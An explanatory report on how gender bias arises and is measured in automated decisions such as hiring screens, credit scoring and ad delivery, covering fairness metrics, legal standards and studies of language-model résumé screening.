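# Gender bias in automated decisions, and whether it grows as AI systems act with less human oversight

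## What counts as gender bias in an automated decision, and how is it measured?

An automated decision is gender-biased when the system treats or affects people of different genders differently and the purpose of the decision does not justify the difference. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, banks to grant credit, hospitals to identify patients who need care, and public agencies to choose which benefit claimants to investigate. In some cases a person reads the system's recommendation and then decides, while in others the output takes effect with little or no review. Human oversight means that a person can actually notice, question and change an automated decision, so an official who approves every recommendation without reading it is not providing oversight.

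Whether a gender gap counts as bias depends partly on whether it is justified. The purpose of cervical screening gives a clinic a reason to invite mostly women, but an employer has no such reason to use software that marks down graduates of women's colleges. Many cases lie between these. Measurement can establish that a gap exists and how large it is, but whether the gap is justified is a matter for argument that statistics alone cannot settle. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper on tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017) calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

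### The systems

A scoring model is the simplest system in use. Its developer gathers records of past cases. For loans, these show what the bank knew about each borrower at the start and whether the borrower repaid. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best predict repayment from that information. For each new applicant, the model produces a number, such as an estimated chance of default, and the bank sets a threshold that turns the number into a yes or a no.

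A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, scores or choices in reply to a prompt. Developers then use post-training to turn the raw model into an assistant that follows instructions and norms. A recruiter can give such a model a job advertisement and a résumé and ask whether to interview the candidate, without collecting past hiring data. Language models can also do a scoring model's work. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) turned rows of personal data into sentences describing, for example, a 57-year-old man with a bachelor's degree who worked 55 hours a week. They then asked language models whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

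An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools and its own earlier output. A recruiting agent might search a database, write notes on the profiles it finds, rank the candidates from those notes and send out invitations. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass work or opinions to one another before a decision is made. Madigan and colleagues had three language models discuss each case for up to five rounds. If the models still disagreed, the last agent's answer became the final decision. Bias amplification means that the gender gap is larger in the final outcome than in the data, model or step it came from. To detect it, a researcher has to measure the gap the same way at both points.

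### Treatment, impact and proxies

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of gender, as when a model takes gender as an input and subtracts points for women. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention gender produces worse outcomes for one gender. For example, a requirement of ten years' unbroken employment would exclude more women if more women than men had taken time out to raise children. The US Supreme Court introduced the concept of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into law in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

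European Union law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably on grounds of sex than another person is, or would be, treated in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the practice and the means are appropriate and necessary. The exception matters for automated decisions because a company can often show that a feature predicts something it has good reason to care about.

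Deleting gender from the data prevents only the crudest disparate treatment, because the data usually still contain proxies, features such as a career break or a turn of phrase from which gender can be partly inferred. The sample profile in Madigan and colleagues' paper contains both "Male" and "Husband", so removing "Male" would not hide the person's gender. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) makes the same point in general terms. The scoring rule in its mathematical model has no access to a person's group, but it can still be biased because the features it does use are distributed differently in the two groups. A developer also can't simply remove every proxy, because some carry relevant information. Weekly working hours, for example, differ between men and women but also help predict income.

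### A hiring example

Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a large number of similar jobs, that 400 of the women and 500 of the men would do the job well, and that a model selects whom to hire. A real employer could not know how many applicants would do well, because it can observe the performance only of those it hires, a limitation known as the problem of selective labels.

| | Women | Men |
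|---|---|---|
| Suited and selected | 320 | 400 |
| Suited but rejected | 80 | 100 |
| Unsuited but selected | 80 | 100 |
| Unsuited and rejected | 520 | 400 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

Most of the common measures are simple fractions of these counts:

- Selection rate = people selected ÷ all applicants. It is 400/1,000 = 0.40 for women and 500/1,000 = 0.50 for men.
- Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the rate of the most-selected group. For women it is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.
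- False negative rate (FNR) = suited people rejected ÷ all suited people. It is 80/400 = 0.20 for women and 100/500 = 0.20 for men.
- False positive rate (FPR) = unsuited people selected ÷ all unsuited people. It is 80/600 = 0.13 for women and 100/500 = 0.20 for men.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = suited people selected ÷ all people selected. It is 320/400 = 0.80 for women and 400/500 = 0.80 for men.

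Researchers also compare plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. Here it is 84% for women and 80% for men, so by that measure the model works better for women, even though it hires fewer of them.

A well-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines issued in 1978 and published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact (EEOC, 2024). The ratio in the example is exactly four-fifths, so it does not fall below the threshold. But the guidelines add that smaller differences can count when they are both statistically and practically significant. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the example's gap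 of ten percentage points would be statistically significant, since it would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

When there are few applicants, a single decision can change the impact ratio substantially. If an employer hires three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 0.75, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. The guidelines therefore allow that a ratio below the threshold may mean little when the numbers are small. The ratio also depends on how strict the screen is. If 95% of men and 90% of women pass a test, the ratio is about 0.95, well above the threshold, even though women fail twice as often as men.

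The rule lost much of its official backing in June 2026, when the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, on the ground that they pushed employers to discriminate by race to even out results. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A claimant must show that the specific practice caused the gap and name an equally effective alternative that would narrow it. The 1978 guidelines put much more of the burden on the employer, who is expected to validate a procedure that has an adverse impact, for instance with evidence that it predicts job performance.

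Who carries that burden matters a good deal when the practice is an opaque model. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated screens can reject qualified people for reasons the employer cannot adequately explain. Burrows wants the law to keep testing whether a screen measures what the job requires. The Justice Department's opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The vote left disparate-impact liability under the statute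 in place. In its summary of the plan, quoted by the National Law Review, the EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The impact ratio is a useful measurement with or without the rule.

### Why the measures conflict

In the example the model is equally good at finding suited women and suited men, and a selected woman is as likely to be suited as a selected man. The false positive rates differ all the same, and no mistake in the model's design is to blame. Chouldechova shows that the four quantities are tied together by an identity, in which p is the base rate, the share of a group that is in fact suited:

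FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from counting. The model correctly selects a share p × (1 − FNR) of each applicant group. For every suited person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuited people, which is one for every four when PPV is 0.8. Multiplying these two terms and dividing by 1 − p, the unsuited share of the group, gives the false positive rate. With PPV at 0.8 and FNR at 0.2 for both groups, the men's base rate of 0.5 gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the women's base rate of 0.4 gives 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.13.

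To close that gap, an employer would have to open another. Hiring 40 more unsuited women would raise the false positive rate for women to 0.20, but their PPV would fall to 320/440, or 0.73. Keeping the PPV at 0.8 at that rate would require hiring 480 suited women, and there are only 400. The employer could instead hire fewer men until their false positive rate fell to 0.13, but if their PPV stayed at 0.8, the model would overlook 47% of suited men and 20% of suited women. Equal selection rates are no easier to reach. If the employer hired 500 women, their PPV would stay at 0.8 only if those 500 included every suited woman who applied.

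Kleinberg and colleagues proved a broader version for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, using three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, means for example that about 70% of the women given a score of 0.7 are suited, and likewise for the men. The second is that suited women and suited men receive the same average score, and the third is that unsuited women and unsuited men do too. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can come close to holding only if the data are close to one of those two cases.

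Both papers grew out of a dispute about race. ProPublica journalists studied COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis shows that both claims were right. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ that much, an equally reliable label must produce unequal error rates. The measures can also conflict when comparing men and women. Early studies of another American risk tool, the PCRA, suggested that it was calibrated by race but not by gender.

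The company and its critics chose different measures because each measure serves a different interest. Vendors, lenders and employers tend to prefer calibration or equal PPV, because a score then means the same thing whoever receives it. There is also a fairness argument for these measures. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if a score means different things for two groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently.

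The false negative rate matters more to a suited applicant, and to a patient whose disease a test might miss. The false positive rate matters most to people for whom selection is a burden, such as an honest benefit claimant whom a model flags for a fraud investigation. In hiring, a false positive benefits the unsuited applicant, and in the example this happens to unsuited men more often than to unsuited women.

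Requiring equal selection rates for men and women protects access to jobs. A regulator might choose this standard because checking it doesn't require knowing who would have performed well. Chouldechova considers it well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. However, it ignores who is selected within each group, so an employer could meet it by choosing men carefully and women at random.

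All the other measures depend on the record of who was "suited", and that record may be biased. If supervisors' ratings decide who counts as a good employee, and supervisors rate women unfairly low, then the women's base rate of 0.4 is partly a result of those ratings. A model would reproduce the supervisors' prejudice even if its PPV was equal for women and men.

### The paired test

Unlike these measures, a paired test shows whether gender itself caused a decision. The tester submits the same case twice, changing only the gender signal, usually a name or a title. Any consistent difference in the answers must come from that signal. Economists have long tested human recruiters this way by sending out identical résumés under different names. Testing software costs far less, and the tester can repeat the test thousands of times.

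Suppose a tester submits 1,000 résumés to a hiring system, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The system invites both versions of 300 résumés, rejects both versions of 640, invites only the man's version of 40, and invites only the woman's version of 20. The invitation rates are 34% for the men's names and 32% for the women's, a gap of two percentage points, but the name changed the outcome for 60 résumés, or 6%. The gap is smaller because the 20 outcomes that favored the woman offset 20 of the 40 that favored the man.

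Names complicate measurement because they can suggest social class as well as gender. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, avoided this problem by giving language models 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asking, for each, whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", two equally qualified candidates. They also swapped the order of the two titles in case the models favoured whichever came first. Their measure, the female callback rate, is the share of a model's recommendations that went to Ms. X. It ranged from 1.4% to 87.3% across models.

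When a model must choose between an equally qualified man and woman, and always gives its likelier answer, even a very slight lean towards men will make it choose the man every time. Such a result does not mean the model would reject nearly every woman in an ordinary pool, where candidates differ in experience and several can be invited.

A paired test isolates the effect of a gender signal, but it does not show what happens to real applicants, whose résumés are not identical. Women and men differ on average in the jobs they apply for, and Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite research in which women preferred flexible jobs with shorter commutes and negotiated less over pay. A paired test holds these differences constant, along with most proxies for gender, so a system could pass it perfectly and still reject women at a higher rate because it penalises career breaks. Even a system that favours women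 in paired tests could select them less often in practice if its other criteria work against them. Paired tests are therefore good evidence about disparate treatment, but measuring disparate impact requires data on real applicants.

### Compared with whom?

A fair assessment of a new screening tool compares its impact ratio with that of the recruiters it replaces, for the same job and a similar pool of applicants. A ratio of 0.85 is an improvement if the recruiters' ratio was 0.70, but worse than before if theirs was 0.95. The result of Kleinberg and colleagues also applies to human judgement, because it holds whether an algorithm or a person produces the scores.

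That record is often incomplete. Recruiters seldom write down a score for everyone they reject, and an employer that changes its software may also change its advertising, which alters who applies. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect each sex, whether a person or a machine runs them. But an agency that follows the guidelines looks first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole process, and will not usually examine the separate steps if the final hiring figures show no adverse impact. A screening tool that rejects too many women can therefore go unnoticed when interviewers later make up the difference, and the problem would become visible only if the interviewers were removed.

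### Which groups the data can show

Most of the datasets used for these measurements record only two genders. Madigan and colleagues, for example, code gender as male or female in both of their financial datasets. Non-binary people are then left out of the results or counted under a label they would not choose. Even when a form offers a third option, often too few people select it to calculate a reliable rate.

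Gender bias can also depend on race, age or motherhood, and a comparison of all women with all men can miss it. Suppose a system selects 45% of men and 45% of women, giving an impact ratio of 1. If half the women are mothers, and the system selects 60% of the women without children and 30% of the mothers, a mother is half as likely to be selected as any other woman and two-thirds as likely as a man. An auditor would find this only if the data recorded who had children, which job applications rarely do. Differences between occupations can also cancel out in the overall figures.

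## How does a system come to treat women and men differently?

Software that screens people rarely contains an instruction to prefer men. A gender gap more often comes from the records a system learns from, the goal its designers set, or adjustments they make later. Several of these can act together, as they probably did in the best-known case, a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned.

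### Labels that record past choices

A scoring model learns from past cases, each with a label recording the outcome the model has to predict. If the label is "hired", the model learns to predict whom recruiters hired. Suppose they hired 10% of the men who applied and 5% of equally qualified women. Any word that appears mainly on women's résumés would then be associated with a lower chance of being hired, and the training procedure would give it a negative weight. The procedure would be working as intended, since the model would be predicting the recruiters' choices well.

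The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on the accounts of five people familiar with the tool, which rated job candidates from one to five stars. An Amazon team began work on it in 2014. The team created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data came from résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men.

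By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool for rating job candidates was not gender-neutral for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Besides showing gender bias, the models recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random.

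The tool's effect on real applicants is uncertain. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

Dastin also does not say what outcome the models learned to predict. This matters because a model trained to predict who was hired would not mark women down merely because few had applied. If women were 10% of applicants and also 10% of those hired, the word "women's" would not help predict who got the job. The penalty suggests either that Amazon had hired women at a lower rate than men or that the models scored candidates by their resemblance to earlier ones. Goodman favours the second explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties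 Union. On this account, the tool looked for résumés like those in its training data, and presumably few of Amazon's existing engineers had attended the women's colleges.

### Proxies that survive deletion

Amazon's repair dealt with particular terms, but the models used tens of thousands of others. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as the ability to program, so differences in wording could have more influence. One of Dastin's sources said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". An engineer looking for gendered terms would have had no obvious reason to remove either verb.

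One such verb is only weak evidence of a résumé writer's gender, but the evidence from many words adds up. Suppose a résumé contains 20 words that are each 1.2 times as common among men as among women. If the words occurred independently, and men and women applied in equal numbers, the odds that a man wrote it would be 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1. Real words tend to occur together, so the evidence builds up more slowly. But the model can disadvantage women without inferring anyone's gender. If its labels favour men, it will give each of these words a small positive weight, and the weights add up to a penalty for most women.

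### Too few women in the training data

When women are scarce in the data, a model can work badly for them even if every label is correct. Training usually minimises the total number of errors, and most of those errors will concern men. For example, rule A might misjudge 10% of men and 30% of women, while rule B misjudges 15% of men and 5% of women. With 900 men and 100 women in the data, rule A makes 120 errors and rule B makes 140, so training selects rule A. With 500 of each, rule A makes 200 errors and rule B makes 100, so training selects rule B.

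A dataset can include many women but few from some groups, such as older women. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025, *Nature*) examined collections of photographs that developers use to train face-recognition systems. In one collection of about 24,000 images from across the web, the women were on average five years younger than the men. Among celebrities on the film site IMDb, whose real ages are public, the gap was 6.5 years, and the most common age was in the twenties for women and 40 for men. A system trained on such pictures has fewer examples of older women to learn from. The study did not test whether such a system recognises older women less accurately.

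Adding more women to the training data does not help if the labels are biased. If an employer unfairly rejected good female applicants, adding more of those rejections would give the model stronger evidence for penalizing women.

### A target that means different things for women and men

Designers often cannot measure what they care about, so they have the model predict something easier to record. This substitute may be a less accurate measure for women than for men. Suppose an employer wants capable staff and trains a model to predict who will still be with the firm after three years. Of every 100 capable men it hires, 80 stay that long, compared with 65 of every 100 capable women, because the firm refuses part-time work to parents returning from leave and more mothers than fathers ask for it. The training data then count 35 of every 100 capable women as failures, but only 20 of every 100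 capable men.

In this example, the personnel records are accurate and no recruiter has misjudged anyone. The model could predict departures perfectly and still underrate women's ability, because some of the women who left within three years did so because of the firm's policy rather than their work. Collecting more data would only make the model better at predicting the wrong thing. To find the fault, an auditor would have to ask why people left.

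### Optimising for cost

A system can also produce a gender gap without biased records. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an advertisement that read "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). A small careers website ran it on Facebook in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18. The ad reached over 20% more men than women. Facebook showed it 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, with 45% more showings to men than to women.

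Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, at a rate of 0.167% against 0.131%. Facebook's algorithm takes account of how likely a user is to click, so a lack of interest among women does not seem to explain why it showed the ad to fewer of them. There was also no shortage of women on Facebook, where they made up 59% of active users worldwide. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the algorithm had learned from local prejudice. The gap in who saw the ad did not vary reliably with women's employment or schooling in a country, or with an index of equal treatment. That check was fairly weak, because many countries lacked data and the analysis grouped them with low-scoring countries.

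Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the gap to the higher price of advertising to women. Whenever a user loads a page, advertisers bid for the space in an automatic auction. The careers website bid at most 20 cents per click at first, and later up to 60 cents in some countries. In separate data, Lambrecht and Tucker found that advertisers paid more to reach women, especially at the ages where the gap in showings was largest. One likely reason is that women control much household spending. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were also more likely than men to buy. If a shop outbids the careers website for a woman's attention, the website's budget goes to the next affordable user, who is more often a man.

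The evidence for this account is indirect, since Facebook does not disclose rival bids. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that clicks from men and women in the Facebook campaign each cost around 12 cents, with a difference of a tiny fraction of a cent. Such a small difference is still consistent with the account, because an advertiser pays only when it wins the auction, so the average leaves out the women for whom other companies bid more.

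Cost does not explain every case. In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) ran a similar advertisement for high-school students on social media. Girls and boys cost the same to reach, but girls still received 24 fewer showings on average. When the campaign group Global Witness tested job advertisements on Facebook, those for mechanics went mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women, according to KVIA, a Texas broadcaster. If price were the only cause, we would expect both to go mostly to men. An algorithm that predicts users' interest from their past behaviour would produce this split more readily than one that only saves money.

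The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta, Facebook's owner, should have monitored and adjusted it to prevent this (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). France's Defender of Rights has also found that the system discriminates indirectly by sex (LexisNexis, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

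An advertiser cannot easily correct the imbalance alone. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, which would have let them pay for the ad to be shown equally often to each. The platform refused the ads because US law forbids aiming a job advertisement at one gender. Lambrecht and Tucker also doubt that publishing the algorithm's code would have alerted regulators to the imbalance, since regulators would probably have seen only a program that keeps advertisers' costs down.

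### What language models learn from text

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. This text contains associations between gender and work, and a model that predicts words well will reproduce them, even though no one has labelled the text as good or bad decisions.

Guilbeault and colleagues used age to check such associations against reality. According to US census data, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age. Yet women appeared younger than men across the almost 1.4 million online pictures and videos the researchers collected from sites such as Google, YouTube and Wikipedia. In sales and service jobs, women were older than men in the census, but Google Images still showed them as younger. The gap tended to be larger in occupations with higher status and pay, although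 the correlation was weak, at about 0.1, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Guilbeault and colleagues then looked for the same association in nine language models. Such models represent each word as a long list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. For each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, the researchers measured whether its list was closer to those of words about men or women, and to those of words about the old or the young. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the two measures had a correlation of 0.87. "Chairman of the board", for example, was closer to words about men and the old, and "secretary" to words about women and the young. Most of the nine models are old by current standards, and such an association does not show how a model would treat an actual applicant.

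In June 2024, researchers had ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations using 16 female and 16 male names. The applicants it invented for female names were 1.6 years younger than those for male names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to score each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants received higher scores, and age helped men more than women. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* summarised this more simply as the chatbot ranking women as less qualified.

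The differences in scores were small. Each additional year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. The résumés also differed in more than the name, so this was not a paired test. The result on résumé writing is more troubling. If a woman asks a chatbot to draft her résumé and fill in the gaps, it may give her a shorter career than it would give a man, and the next reader will see only that version.

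GPT-4o mini had been through both pretraining and post-training, so the experiment cannot show which stage produced the pattern. According to Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, it is nearly impossible to trace exactly how ChatGPT acquired its biases because AI companies keep their training methods secret.

### What post-training changes

Some developers publish a model both before and after post-training, which allows a direct comparison. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 9 pretrained and 20 post-trained models, including ten matched pairs. They built résumés for 177 US occupations and added a block of text stating each candidate's gender, race and disability status. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates whose qualifications differed. Wang and colleagues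 then estimated how much each characteristic contributed to the choice:

log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = gender weight × gender difference + the other weighted differences

The gender difference is 1 if A is a woman and B a man, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if they share a gender. A positive gender weight therefore means an advantage for women. In the matched pairs, the weights changed as follows:

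| Characteristic | Weight before post-training | Weight after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 |

Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the female advantage by 396%, but from a very small starting weight, 0.026, to about 0.127. In a choice between a woman and a man who are otherwise identical, the pretrained models would pick the woman about 50.6% of the time and the post-trained models about 53.2%, a difference of roughly 2.5 percentage points.

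The pretrained models also made little use of the résumés, and their choices were close to random. Post-training raised the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%. Being a woman was worth as much as 3.3 months of work experience before post-training and 3.8 months afterwards. The female advantage grew by between about a tenth and a half relative to the qualifications. Much of the fivefold rise in the weight on gender therefore reflects models becoming more responsive to everything in the résumé. An employer would still see the full effect, because the models on sale have been through post-training.

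Across all 20 post-trained models, women were about 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, a ratio of roughly 53 to 47. Wang and colleagues took their figure for human employers from an analysis of 169 experiments with fictitious applications in several countries, in which women received 4% more positive replies than men. The models' preference is in the same direction and looks about three times as large. Some of the difference may come from the method, because the models had to choose one candidate, while an employer can reply to both.

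Post-training favours women, but the reason is less certain. Wang and colleagues examined the safety portion of the post-training data for Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. Some examples argue for the equal standing of women, Black people or disabled people, and disabled people received the least such support. They were also the only one of these groups that the post-trained models penalised on average. This fits the idea that material meant to counter prejudice pushed the models past neutrality. The match is imperfect, though, because advocacy for racial equality was slightly more common than advocacy for gender equality, yet Black candidates had a smaller advantage than women. To settle the question, someone would have to retrain a model without this material and repeat the test.

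The results for ChatGPT and for these 20 models are compatible because the studies tested different tasks. Wang and colleagues gave the male and female versions of each résumé the same work history, while Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT invent one. A model could give women less experience when it writes résumés and still prefer the woman when two candidates have the same history. Gender bias can therefore come from data, from design or from efforts to correct bias, and fixing one source may not fix the others. Balanced training data would not have changed the price of showing women the science-careers advertisement, and a model pretrained on perfectly balanced text could still acquire a preference in post-training.

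## Do AI hiring tools favour men or women?

Researchers have found some hiring models that favour men, some that favour women, and some with no measurable gap. Most tests of recent language models show a small average preference for women, which fits the evidence that post-training pushes models towards favouring women. But a few models strongly favour men, and a model with a small average gap can still favour men in some occupations and women in others.

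### Tests in which men did better

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. A recruiter can use one to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, simulated this with three embedding models, more than 500 résumés and a similar number of job descriptions from nine occupations. They put names typical of men or women on the résumés and tested, for each model and occupation, whether one gender's résumés were among the closest matches more often. Men's names had a significant advantage in 51.9% of the 27 tests and women's names in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the remaining 37%.

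These percentages are shares of tests, so they show how often men had an advantage but not how large it was. With enough résumés, even a gap of one percentage point would be statistically significant. Not all men benefited, and Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that the discrimination was worst for Black men.

When models chose between "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's study, they also chose the man more often, especially for higher-paying jobs, eWeek reported. The study tested six models, including versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma (The Register, 2025). All six are open models, which anyone can download, and fairly small, with seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Women got 1.4% of callbacks from Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, and 87.3% from Gemma,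 which amounts to a 97-point lead for men with Ministral and a 75-point lead for women with Gemma.

### Tests in which women did better

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 language models a job description and two résumés from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Each model had to pick the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and repeated the test, so that any difference between the résumés would cancel out. All 22 models favoured women across 70 professions. Overall, the models chose the woman about 57% of the time.

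An, Huang and colleagues asked five leading models to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned gender and race (summarised in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, 2025). Women scored slightly higher than men with similar qualifications, but Black men scored lower. If an employer accepted everyone above a certain score, these differences would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points.

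*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used a test closer to a recruiter's first screen. Thirteen models answered yes or no to two versions of each application, one from a man and one from a woman. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. It accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. Those figures imply about 48,000 pairs, so the applicant's gender changed the outcome in about 5% of them. Ten other models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points. The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap.

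| Study | Task | Models | Women's advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" | 6 | −97 to +75, depending on the model |
| Rozado | Choose one of two résumés | 22 | About +14 on average |
| An and colleagues | Score each résumé | 5 | Up to about +3, but not relative to every group of men |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Say yes or no to each application | 13 | −1.9 to +5.8, depending on the model |

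### Why the results differ

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. When Rozado asked the models to score each résumé separately instead of choosing between two, women's advantage became negligible. A slight preference changes scores only slightly, but when a model must choose one candidate, the same preference can produce a gap as large as Ministral's 97-point lead for men.

Other scoring tests have produced small gaps. *FAIRE* (2025) compared résumé scores before and after adding a gender cue and found changes of mostly fractions of a point. GPT-4o raised men's scores by 0.14 points in information technology and women's by 0.02 in human resources. The smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered scores for both genders in almost every field. In human resources, men's scores fell by 0.52 points and women's by 0.34, so comparing only men with women would have shown a gap of 0.18 points and missed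 most of the effect.

Most of the models Rozado tested also tended to pick whichever candidate was listed first. Suppose a model ignores gender but picks the first candidate 60% of the time. If the tester always lists the man first, the model will seem to favour men by 20 percentage points. Listing each candidate first equally often removes this error from the average. But recruiting software may list real candidates in an order unrelated to merit, such as the date they applied, and the model's preference would then affect who gets the job.

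Studies also differ in how they signal gender. In Rozado's test, adding a line that stated the candidate's gender increased the preference for women. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models selected white men less often than other candidates. The models also overrated candidates more often when awards or extracurricular activities made their demographic group explicit. Names are a less precise signal, because Wilson and Caliskan found that models' selections also depended on how common a name was in written text, which has nothing to do with gender.

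When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label equally often to men and women, the gender gap disappeared. This is good evidence that the names caused the gap. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* concludes that masking demographic details can help, but recommends that employers still monitor the results for each group.

Models' preferences have changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave every model the same test, and only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, favoured men. Models that favoured women more also tended to favour Black candidates more, as we would expect if post-training had shifted both preferences together. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, found slight preferences for women and non-white candidates and also suspected post-training was the cause. The comparison of 29 models before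 and after post-training supports that explanation.

The models' age can't be the whole explanation, because Ministral and Gemma both came out in 2024 and are similar in size, yet they are at opposite ends of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's results. Differences in the two companies' training are a more likely cause, although the study did not test this. Developers train the embedding models to match texts rather than to answer questions as an assistant would, so post-training meant to make an assistant fair may have had little influence on them.

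A single model can favour men for one job and women for another. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found lower callback rates for women in male-dominated occupations and higher rates in occupations associated with women. The same model would therefore look worse for women in a test that used mostly engineering jobs than in one that used mostly nursing jobs. In a study of Mexican résumés, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) also found that the effect of gender depended on the occupation, but their results did not always follow this pattern, since women had the advantage for chief financial officer.

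### Opposite gaps that cancel out

*Automating Inequality?*, published in *PNAS* on 16 November 2026, examined these differences between occupations in detail. The study covers a process that job seekers may increasingly encounter, in which one AI system writes the résumé and another evaluates it (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026).

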